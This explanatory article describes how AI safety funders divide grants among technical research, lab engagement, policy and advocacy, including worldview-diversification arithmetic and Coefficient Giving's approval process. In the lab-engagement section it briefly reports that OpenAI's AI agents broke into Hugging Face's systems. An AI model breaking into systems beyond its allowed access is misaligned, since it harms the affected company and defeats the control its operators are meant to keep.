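# How AI safety funders spread grants across conflicting strategies

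## The funders, the strategies and what makes two bets incompatible

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including human extinction. Part of that work happens at the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the rest happens in non-profits, research groups and campaigns that have little to sell and depend on donations, mostly from a small number of rich people.

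The recipients disagree with each other. Some work with AI companies, while others want governments to stop those companies from training more powerful systems. The same donor may fund both in the same year. This looks like confusion from outside, and sometimes it may be. To tell whether it is, readers need to know who makes the decisions and what makes two grants incompatible.

### Donors and grantmakers

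Grantmakers advise on where donors' money should go, or decide outright, and usually own none of it themselves. They look for organisations worth funding, review their plans and budgets, ask others about the people involved and write a recommendation. Where no suitable organisation exists, they may look for somebody to found one.

Few people work as AI safety grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and most of that capital depends on a tiny number of advisers. A new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The writer had reason to make the job sound important, but the staff numbers are indeed small. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026),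 a running directory of the field, counts 43 people on the AI grant teams of Coefficient Giving, by far the biggest funder.

When two grants conflict, the disagreement behind them may be between two donors, between two employees who spend the same donor's money, or between a donor and an adviser.

### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's own staff choose the grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to the organization's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

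The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and its main 2026 round also includes Moskovitz as a donor. Part-time evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, judge the applications, but the donors can still decline to pay. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on their giving. It also runs private funds for donors of more than $100,000, and its own grantmakers find the recipients. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, makes both grants and for-profit investments. It seeks no outside donations, and its staff find most of the grants themselves. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's team that covers AI safety.

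There are also a number of smaller funds, some less than a year old. The details come from Manifund, except that *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the funders on that platform choose.

| Fund | Whose money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries; nothing from major AI companies or their employees | Its own team |
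| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, two other funds and some individuals | Each funder, who picks which evaluators to follow or gives directly |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | A staff of about one, under its founder JueYan Zhang |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Programme staff, mostly through calls for proposals |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | Its own staff |
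| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | The foundation he set up with his sister Lisa |
| Manifund | Donors who use its public platform | Those donors, and regranters with budgets of their own |
| Transformative AI Fund | Donors to the fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 | Lowe Lundin, with two part-time advisers |

The funders on this list overlap rather than forming rival camps. Tallinn and Moskovitz each appear more than once, and different funders often support the same grantee. The technical research group FAR.AI, for example, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters.

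### The marginal dollar

Grantmakers need to know whether an organisation is good, but it is more useful to know what the next dollar (the marginal dollar) would add, given the money the organisation already has. Another million may achieve far less at an excellent institute with three years of funds in the bank than at a decent one about to miss its payroll.

An extra dollar is normally worth less to a grantee the more funding it already has, because it hires the people it most needs first. The terms of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant reflect something like this. The recipient is Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and the headline sum is $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a firm base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the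 researchers turn out to need.

Mowshowitz explains that each participant on Lightcone Commons draws a curve for every organisation, showing how valuable additional money to it would be. The funders then take turns giving to whichever organisation ranks highest on their own curves at that point.

Mowshowitz is one critic of this habit, even though he evaluates grants for SFF and Lightcone Commons. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, his guide for donors, has a section titled "Do Not Think Only On the Margin" (Mowshowitz, 2025). One problem with thinking this way is that if two donors each expect the other to fund a good charity, each will see almost no value in giving it another dollar, and the charity may get nothing from either.

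### Four kinds of work

AI safety grants pay for technical research, lab engagement, policy work and advocacy. These categories are rough, and many grantees do more than one kind of work, but each kind makes the most sense given a particular belief about AI.

Technical researchers try to make AI systems themselves safer. Their central problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it becomes more capable than they are. Resolution's founders, for example, argue that AI systems have recently become able to make real progress on the theory of alignment, so a well-funded team can automate part of the research and keep pace with the companies. The grant rests on the belief that alignment is *tractable in time*, meaning that researchers can solve enough of it before someone builds superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything.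 Resolution thinks this could happen within a few years, so the research would have to progress quickly.

Lab engagement means working with, funding, advising or investing in the companies that build AI. Redwood Research is mainly a technical laboratory, but some of its recent work is lab engagement. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Coefficient Giving is paying for Redwood's expansion. A funder who thinks lab engagement is worthwhile has to believe that the companies will keep building powerful systems whatever outsiders do, and that people inside them will change their practice when someone shows them a fault. Tallinn and several foundations also joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft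 and OpenAI in supporting the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Policy work, as distinct from campaigning, consists of research and advice for the people who write and enforce rules. The Astralis Foundation, for example, supports the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Astralis has been unusually plain about the belief behind some of its policy funding. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals that it runs with Macroscopic, is based on the premise that AI is more likely to turn out safe if a wider range of democratic countries helps shape it. Policy grants generally rest on the assumptions that governments can still affect the outcome and that good advice is one of the things they lack.

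Advocacy seeks particular limits on AI through campaigns, lobbying and public communication. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found and fund, runs public campaigns under names such as "Protect What's Human". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* describes the group Pause AI marching from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's and then X's. The blog's author was about to serve as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The most far-reaching demand comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, is among the Recommenders named in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want an international halt. Campaigning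 for a halt rests on the beliefs that alignment is *not* tractable in time and that public pressure can move governments to act on that. Milder advocacy, such as a campaign for liability laws, can make sense even to someone who thinks that alignment is going rather well.

### Opposed premises

Two grants are incompatible bets if their justifications cannot both be true or their aims cannot both succeed. The first kind of conflict is much easier to tolerate.

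The best case for funding Resolution rests on the assumption that alignment is tractable in time, while the best case for funding MIRI's campaign rests on the assumption that it is not. One of these assumptions is false, but a donor who funds both isn't necessarily making a mistake, because nobody knows which one it is and the money has to go out before anyone finds out.

Funding two groups whose premises contradict each other need not be a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is tractable in time. The first million dollars to the research group would do 10 units of good if it is and none if it is not, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The first million to the campaign would do 6 units of good if alignment is intractable and none otherwise, so its expected value is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The donor therefore gives the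 first million to research. A second million to research would do less good, say 8 units instead of 10, so its expected value is only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. Since this is less than 3.6, the donor gives the second million to the campaign.

The donor in the example splits the money for two reasons. The first is that the donor is unsure whether alignment is tractable. At 90% confidence that it is, the first million to the campaign would be worth 0.6 units and the second million to research 7.2, so the donor would fund research for a long time before giving anything to the campaign. The second reason is that each additional million is worth less than the last. Had research stayed at 10 units per million, the donor would have kept funding research alone, whether unsure or not. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to spread grants, though people often speak as if it were.

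These two organisations also conflict less than it appears. One of Resolution's stated purposes is to find evidence of why alignment is hard, which a campaign for a halt could use. A halt would give alignment researchers more time.

The calculation leaves out harm, because it assumed that a grant whose premise turns out false does no good at worst. Suppose that alignment research, in a world where the problem is intractable, gives companies and governments false comfort and does 5 units of damage. The first million to research is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, well below the campaign's 3.6. An evaluator who put the damage at 10 units would get −2 and would pay to prevent the grant. Two careful people can therefore agree on the odds of success and still disagree about whether a grant has positive expected value. Any funder with more than one evaluator needs a rule for handling such disagreements.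 It could average the two opinions, let the enthusiast go ahead or give the sceptic a veto, and these rules lead to quite different grants.

### Opposed aims

People who agreed on every fact about alignment could still fund aims that exclude each other. One aim is to make the leading lab safer, on the reasoning that if somebody is going to build the most powerful systems, it should be a company that takes the danger seriously. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies were young at the time and made safety central to their public messaging. The rival aim is that nobody develops frontier systems, at least for some years. A treaty that achieved this would prevent any company, however careful, from leading that development.

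Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* by Shapira (2026), who served as an SFF Recommender that year. Yet the priorities Tallinn has set for his giving include speed limits on training large models, committees that can veto their release, and global off-switches. Shapira sorts Tallinn's priorities into "restrictive" efforts, which would hold AI back, and "constructive" ones, which accept that it may come anyway and try to make it go as well as possible.

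Some restrictions are compatible with a safer lab leading the field. Such a lab could operate under liability laws, and it might welcome a labelling rule that also bound its competitors. The two strategies conflict only when the restriction amounts to a halt. Even then, a donor who cares mainly about human survival can defend funding both as separate chances of the same result. But the two strategies cannot both succeed, and further alignment research will not change that, though it might resolve a conflict between bets that rest on opposed premises.

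### Grants that get in each other's way

One grant can also lower another's chance of success even when their premises and aims are compatible. A campaign that shames an AI company may make its managers less willing to let outside researchers in, and a research partnership may improve the company's reputation, which makes the campaigners' case harder to argue. A grantmaker who looks at one proposal at a time will tend to miss these effects.

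## Dividing a budget between worldviews

A funder can deal with some disagreements before any proposal arrives by deciding how much money each worldview will get. Open Philanthropy did this from 2016 under the name "worldview diversification", putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews rather than giving everything to the one that looked best. These worldviews were further apart than most rival AI strategies, since their supporters disagreed about whether to spend money on malaria nets, the treatment of hens or preventing the end of civilisation.

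### The 2016 argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, set out the reasoning for dividing a budget between worldviews in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving over others. The set combines beliefs about facts, about morality and about how to reason when unsure of both.

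His main example compares helping people with helping hens. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year is worth as much as a person's, 100 times as much if the person's year is worth 100 times more, and none if hens have no moral weight. Hardly any plausible set of values makes the two causes equally good.

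Karnofsky gave the argument for funding only one worldview before he argued against it. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it the best bet. This argument assumes risk neutrality, which means maximizing the expected amount of good even if there is a large chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral. Investors diversify because losing all their money would ruin them, but a foundation suffers no comparable ruin when its grants fail. Karnofsky therefore needed other reasons to diversify, ones that would persuade a risk-neutral funder.

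He started from two conditions. The first was deep uncertainty, meaning that he could imagine coming to regard any of several worldviews as the best after more careful thought. The second was diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, he guessed that beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, giving 10 times as much would achieve only about twice as much.

With those figures, splitting can beat concentrating even in expected value. Suppose there are ten worldviews and one looks five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. Giving the favourite the whole budget instead of a tenth only doubles the good it does, from 5 units to 10. Karnofsky thought that undiscovered mistakes strengthened the case for splitting. Suppose one of the ten is really worth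 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, and nobody knows which. An even split always funds the valuable one and achieves at least 1,008 units, while backing the favourite alone achieves about 208 on average.

The even split is no longer the best choice once the favourite is more than nine times as good as the others, and the hen campaigns came out either 10,000 times better than malaria nets or worthless. Karnofsky conceded that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable once he allowed for doubts about his whole way of estimating expected value, though he admitted that this kind of uncertainty was hard to model. This claim of rough comparability is the weakest step in the essay, because the expected-value argument depends on it and the only detailed estimate he gave contradicts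 it.

Another of his arguments does not depend on the comparison. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before they knew which of them would have it, they might agree that whoever became very rich would put some money into everybody's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person would give up about half of what they could have done for their own cause, while the others would get far more than they otherwise would have. Philosophers call this reasoning behind a veil of ignorance. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares it to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share any winnings. Unlike those friends, animal advocates never made an agreement with Moskovitz, so the argument will persuade only people who think that an agreement they *would* have made puts some obligation on them.

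The remaining reasons are practical. Hiring good staff and learning a field takes years, so working in several fields gives a foundation option value, meaning it can expand quickly in one of them if its opinions change. Such a foundation can also advise donors who don't share its best guess. And if it makes ten very different long-shot bets and they all fail, it learns that something is wrong with its judgement, which it could not learn from a single failure. Karnofsky thought these arguments applied to large funders but not to an individual giving even $100,000 a year.

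### When splitting does the most good

Karnofsky's arithmetic compares an even split with no split. Finding the *best* split takes a formula for what money buys.

Let xᵢ be the money that goes to worldview i, and let B be the whole budget. Give each worldview a weight wᵢ, equal to credence times stakes. Credence is the probability that the worldview is right, and stakes are how much good a given sum does if it is. Now suppose that the good done grows with the logarithm of the money, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount. The funder wants to maximise

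w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₙ ln xₙ, where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B.

One more dollar for worldview i adds wᵢ/xᵢ. At the best allocation this must be the same for every worldview, since otherwise the funder could do more good by moving a dollar from a lower figure to a higher one. It follows that

xᵢ = B × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Each worldview gets a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight. But if returns are linear, one more dollar for worldview i adds wᵢ however much it already has, so the whole budget should go to the worldview with the largest weight.

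A funder might give three worldviews credences of 50, 30 and 20%. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, the best split gives them 50, 30 and 20% of the money. But supporters of the third might say that a dollar does 100 times as much good if they are right. If the funder accepts this, the weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 20, and the third worldview gets 20/20.8, or about 96%. The first gets 2.4%, although the funder still thinks it is the most likely to be true.

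The logarithm describes what money buys, so the result doesn't depend on disliking risk. But the logarithm does favor splitting, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable and so gives every worldview something. A more realistic curve is ln(1 + x/k), where k is the sum at which the next dollar is half as valuable as the first. If k is $10 million and the stakes are equal, the 20% worldview starts to receive money once the budget passes $20 million. If the 20% worldview's stakes are 100 times larger, the 50% worldview gets nothing until the budget passes $390 million.

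Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does twice the good, which implies slightly more concentration than logarithmic returns do. If that held at every scale, good would grow as x to the power 0.3, and the three shares would be about 57, 28 and 15% with equal stakes. In his example of ten worldviews, the best plan would give the favourite 53% of the budget and achieve 15.7, compared with 14 for the even split. Diminishing returns therefore justify some diversification, but the amount depends heavily on the stakes.

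### The buckets of 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published an update, again by Karnofsky, that turned the idea into a tentative plan for its budget. It would divide the capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The update names three main worldviews:

- a long-termist one, which judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation;
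- a near-termist, human-centric one, which judges them by how much they improve people's lives over a shorter period;
- a near-termist, animal-inclusive one, which covers the same period but gives animals significant moral weight.

The alternative, which Karnofsky called the default approach, was to score all grants on one scale and fund the best. He had come to doubt that a single scale was possible, because the same probabilities can favor different grants depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a hen matters 1% as much as a person and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.1% of a person on average, and grants to help hens come out ahead because hens are so cheap to help. Measured in hen lives, a person is worth 100 hens if hens matter and an astronomical number if they don't, so the average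 is astronomical and grants to help people come out ahead.

This matters for the formula above because every weight depends on the stakes. If there is no correct unit for comparing stakes across two moralities, nobody can say whether the third worldview deserves 20% of the money or 96%. Karnofsky found measuring in human lives more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing a unit. Some people also distrust giving based on speculative estimates, and he thought it unfair to settle their objection with a calculation that uses such estimates.

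He also described what he called outlier opportunities. In his example, campaigns for hens do the equivalent of five human life-years of good per dollar, while the best ordinary charities for people need $500 to improve one life-year. A funder then gets the chance to improve two million human life-years for $1 million. This is about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the ordinary charities for people, but less than half as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. A funder who ranked every grant on a single scale would reject it. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it, and a funder with a separate human-centric bucket would do so.

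The size of each bucket would depend partly on credence and partly on the total value at stake. Karnofsky imagined having 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, with B's opportunities 1,000 times as good if B is right. Splitting by credence gives B 20% of the budget, and the logarithmic formula gives it 99.6%. He expected the split to fall somewhere between such extremes, with no formula for the compromise. Staff would write down their own numbers and discuss the differences, and Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

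Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the capital for long-termist giving. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", at first mainly the charities that GiveWell recommends. He also wanted to give at least $50 million a year each to policy causes and scientific research, partly because experience in those fields would help under any worldview. He chose the 10% by judgment rather than deriving it from a worldview. He and the others on Open Philanthropy's board felt uneasy about giving only to speculative causes, and he thought that less than 1% was clearly too little and more than 50% clearly too much.

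From then on, staff would compare a grant with the last dollar they expected to spend in the same bucket rather than with every other use of the money, so the long-termist staff would not have to show that their grants did more good than malaria nets.

### What a fairness agreement changes

Karnofsky wanted the split between buckets to reflect credence, stakes and "fairness agreements", which are bargains that the buckets' representatives might have struck. In his example, the long-termist bucket gets more if the risk of civilisation collapsing for good turns out to be high, and the near-termist bucket gets more if the risk turns out to be low.

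A made-up example shows how both sides can gain. Two managers have $50 million each and think high and low risk are equally likely. The long-termist manager values each million at 10 units if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. The near-termist manager values each million at 1 unit either way. They agree that the long-termist will have $60 million if the risk is high and $30 million if it is low, and that the near-termist will have the rest. The near-termist's expected budget rises from $50 million to $55 million. The long-termist's expected value rises from 275 units to 315, because the long-termist has more money when it is most useful.

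If the risk turns out to be high, the long-termist ends up with 60% of the money. The logarithmic formula, with equal credences and stakes of 10 to 1, would have given them 91%. Under a fairness agreement, high stakes increase a worldview's budget only by as much as the other side would have accepted in advance.

Many other bargains would also leave both managers better off, so they need a rule for choosing one. Karnofsky mentioned two rules from the literature but did not choose between them. Minimax relative concession picks the bargain that minimises the largest sacrifice either side makes, relative to the most that side could have hoped for. Variance normalisation rescales each side's values so that both have the same variance across the options, then picks the option with the highest total.

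A harder problem is that nobody made the deal beforehand. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Wiblin and Harris (2021) interviewed Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who worked on these allocations. She found the basic idea compelling but saw no firm way to decide what the parties would have expected. For example, whether factory farms hold more animals than one should have predicted depends on the date from which one imagines predicting. If the imaginary bargain happened at the beginning of the universe, a long-termist would give up nearly all influence in small universes for control of the largest possible one, and ours may well count as small. Cotra preferred to start from what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy believed in about 2010, so that a cause would gain money if it had surprised them since. She suggested letting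 such agreements govern perhaps a quarter of the money.

### Inconsistent exchange rates

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows a drawback of separate standards. It considers a funder that gives each cause a fixed sum every year. By not moving money between causes, the funder implies how much one cause's results are worth in terms of another's. These implied exchange rates can contradict each other as opportunities change from year to year.

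Suppose that in the first year, another $1 million for cause Green would produce 10 units of green good, while the last $1 million for cause Red produces 2 units of red good. The funder moves no money, which implies that 2 reds are worth at least 10 greens. In the second year, the last $1 million for Green produces 4 greens, while another $1 million for Red would produce 6 reds. The funder again moves nothing, which implies that 4 greens are worth at least 6 reds and contradicts the first judgement. Had the funder started from the same split each year, but moved $1 million from Red to Green in the first year and $1 million from Green to Red in the second, it would have had 6 more greens and 4 more reds. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, because it gives more of one thing without giving less of another.

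Sempere accepted that trade between worldviews would probably remove the flaw, but he called such solutions hacks. The terms of trade would depend on how stubbornly each side bargained. He thought a funder would do better to work out how much it values different outcomes, then divide its money so that the last dollar is equally valuable everywhere. He acknowledged that nobody can yet make the necessary comparisons well. Open Philanthropy had likewise called its way of comparing focus areas very intuitive and heuristic.

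One commenter on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* pointed out that the problem has little to do with worldviews, since a funder with only one cause would waste money in the same way if it spent a fixed sum every year. In the example above, if Red's manager saves $1 million from the first year for the second, and Green's manager brings $1 million forward, the result is the same 6 greens and 4 reds, without any trade between them. The 2018 update already let each bucket save money when its current opportunities were worse than its expected last dollar. Sempere's objection therefore applies mainly to fixed annual budgets. Open Philanthropy did try to keep annual budgets fairly stable so that specialist staff could plan, and another commenter noted that few organisations could survive funding that swung between $20 million and $300 million.

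The same exchange raised a danger of letting buckets trade with each other. If the people in charge of an AI risk bucket become more alarmed every year, they might borrow from the farm animal bucket and promise to repay it when they calm down, which may never happen. The commenter argued that a separate animal bucket was meant to protect animal welfare work in case the worries about AI were badly mistaken. The objection to keeping the buckets separate was that, as the alarm grew, the funder would give up more and more catastrophe prevention for each gain in animal welfare.

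### Which worldviews count, and under what rule

A scheme that protects each worldview also depends on how the worldviews are counted. Combining a long-term or near-term focus with an animal-inclusive or human-centric one gives four worldviews. Karnofsky merged the two long-termist ones because they recommend much the same grants. Under the simplest rule he considered, splitting the budget equally between worldviews, this merger would cut the long-termist share from a half to a third without any change in anyone's beliefs. Weighting by credence solves this, because a merged worldview keeps the credence of both its parts.

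A funder that divides its budget between worldviews must still decide which worldviews get any credence. Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy excluded the view that charity begins at home because the organisation had set out to be impartial. She had some sympathy for a worldview centred on economic growth, and less certainty about one centred on civic institutions. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that the choice of causes had also depended partly on finding the right person to run each one. None of this is unreasonable, but a worldview without a sympathiser on the staff had little chance of getting a share of the budget.

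Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed other rules. In a *moral parliament*, each moral theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. The *property rights* approach divides resources among the theories' representatives in proportion to credence and lets them trade or lend their shares. Under *sortition*, which Sempere also criticised, the funder chooses which theory to follow at random, with probabilities equal to the theories' credences. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the parties' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that party's credence. Multiplying all of one party's gains by 100 multiplies every possible product by the same factor, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating its stakes.

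The table applies several rules to the worldview with 20% credence from the earlier example. The Nash figure assumes that gains are proportional to money and that no worldview gets anything without a deal.

| Rule | Share with equal stakes | Share with stakes 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, linear returns | 0% | 100% |
| Expected value, logarithmic returns | 20% | 96% |
| Expected value, ten times the money doing twice the good | 15% | 99% |
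| Property rights, before any trade | 20% | 20% |
| Nash bargaining | 20% | 20% |
| Equal buckets | 33% | 33% |

The rules that leave out stakes protect a funder from being swayed by anyone who claims that their cause is astronomically important, but they also give such a claim no extra weight when it is true.

### Where AI safety sits

Karnofsky's worldviews differ mainly over whom to help and how far to trust speculative reasoning. Someone who funds alignment research and someone who funds a campaign to halt AI development often want to help the same people, but disagree about whether researchers can solve the problem in time. The 2018 update lists the risks of advanced AI among the causes for long-termist money, along with pandemics and war between major powers, so both funders would usually draw on the same bucket.

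Karnofsky noted that reducing global catastrophic risks could be worthwhile for the sake of people already alive, so a near-termist bucket might also fund AI safety. His definition of a worldview is broad enough to include "alignment is tractable in time", a debatable view that favours a certain kind of giving. He also allowed for more worldviews and for buckets with narrower criteria.

But a footnote in the update suggests that Karnofsky would not have used a bucket for this purpose. Some people give animals no weight because they believe, as a matter of fact, that animals are not conscious. Karnofsky thought the right way to handle uncertainty about that question was the default approach of assigning a probability and calculating. Whether alignment is tractable is also largely a question of fact, so by the same reasoning a funder should put research and campaigning on one scale, such as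 the probability of a good long-run future, and compare the effect of the next dollar given to each.

Similarly, Cotra said that diminishing returns were a reason to diversify much more *within* a worldview than between worldviews, since a committed long-termist would always find a better use for the next dollar than helping people today. This abandons much of the expected-value argument of 2016. As an example of diversifying within a worldview, she said that Open Philanthropy funded both AI and biosecurity because, although AI was probably the bigger problem, the last dollar spent on it would do less than a dollar spent on pandemics. She described her own research as mostly about how much money each worldview should have, and only occasionally about which broad strategy to follow within one.

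For choices between AI strategies, then, the method offers ordinary expected-value reasoning and a good deal of delegation. In the update, Open Philanthropy says that after setting a stable budget for a focus area, it would leave most decisions about individual grants to the specialists. Two of the 2016 arguments still apply, though they don't determine how much each strategy should get. Knowing both AI companies and campaigners gives a funder option value, and people who disagree about AI could make a veil-of-ignorance agreement as easily as people who disagree about how much hens matter.

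Separate buckets also work badly when one evaluator thinks another's grant is harmful. Suppose one evaluator thinks a grant for lab engagement will do 4 units of good, another thinks it will do 6 units of damage, and the funder trusts them equally. On a single scale, the estimates average to −1, so the funder rejects the grant. If each evaluator has a separate bucket, the first can make the grant anyway. The second can offer something in return for dropping it, if the scheme allows deals, or spend money on undoing its effects. Near-termists and long-termists seldom face this problem, because they mostly consider each other's grants poor value rather than dangerous. With separate buckets, a colleague who believes in working with AI companies couldn't spend a campaigner's budget, but could still fund work that harms the campaign.

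## How Coefficient Giving spreads its AI safety grants

Coefficient Giving leaves most choices between AI strategies to the specialists who investigate grants. How it spreads its money therefore depends on who those specialists are, how freely they can act and which proposals they receive.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Across all causes, the organisation gave just over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

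Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams each cover a theme, and together they hedge between early and late arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Another team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, works on what to do if it arrives within a few years. So the organisation deliberately diversifies over timing, but its 2026 update describes no similar division between staff who think alignment can be solved in time and staff who think it can't.

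### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. An investigator finds a possible grantee, talks to them and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague is interested, the investigator looks into the plans, the risks and what the grantee would do with larger or smaller sums, typically over one to three months. Senior staff then read a fuller case and decide whether to approve the grant conditionally. An outside partner such as Good Ventures does the legal checks and pays the grant. After that, the investigator asks for updates, commonly every six months.

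Conditional approval effectively decides whether a grant is funded, since more than 99.5% of the grants that pass it have eventually received their money. The donors have more influence over which areas get funding than over individual grants. Good Ventures, for example, withdrew from some areas in 2024.

Staff can now move much faster than this timetable suggests. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

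Coefficient Giving may turn down a useful proposal. In a comment under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the post's author explained that a group might be able to use more money well and still fall below the "ROI bar", the return Coefficient Giving expects from its marginal dollar. For AI, this return is mostly a matter of judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists six main considerations: the project's theory of change (the steps by which it is meant to reduce the risk), the applicant's track record, strategic judgement, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Reviewers weigh these "holistically", without assigning points.

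This reflects what Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving, which applies Karnofsky's risk neutrality to single grants. A funder can accept that many grants achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. There is usually little evidence for a long shot when the funder has to decide, so somebody must have the authority to fund it anyway.

### How much one grantmaker can decide

The organisation's answer has been to trust the specialist. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, argued that keeping the number of decision-makers small lets a foundation make grants that rest on deep knowledge of a field, because the specialist doesn't have to bring a whole committee up to the same level. A 2017 update to her post turned this into the "50/40/10 rule" for programme officers, the specialists in charge of an area:

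- Senior staff should understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking.
- Up to another 40% can go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- Up to 10% can go to grants that meet neither condition, after a much shorter approval process.

An officer with $100 million could therefore put up to $50 million into grants that senior staff did not actively agree with. Coefficient Giving's current description of its process doesn't mention the three percentages, but says some senior programme staff have small pools for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval.

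For ordinary grants, requiring fewer sign-offs has a similar effect. Suppose each senior colleague has an independent 50% chance of approving a divisive proposal. It has a one-in-eight chance of passing if it needs three approvals, but a one-in-two chance if it needs only one. A funder that requires few sign-offs will therefore make more of the bold grants that a committee would have rejected, and also more of the harmful ones.

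An evaluator who thinks a grant is harmful can thus stop it if the grant needs their approval, even if another evaluator favours it. A sceptic on another team can argue against the grant, but no published rule gives them a veto or combines their estimate of the harm with the investigator's estimate of the benefit.

Investigators consider the harm a grant might do. Toner's list of early questions includes a grant's potential risks and downsides, and applicants to the governance call had to identify how their projects might fail or do damage. Reviewers for that call also considered downsides for other people, though the call's example is the time of evaluators and collaborators. The 2017 checks on discretionary grants were meant to avoid risks to Open Philanthropy itself. None of these published procedures includes a step at which staff compare a proposal with the other grants it might undermine.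 An experienced investigator may do so unprompted, but a proposal for a campaign against OpenAI could pass every stage without anyone asking whether Redwood Research would lose its access to the company as a result.

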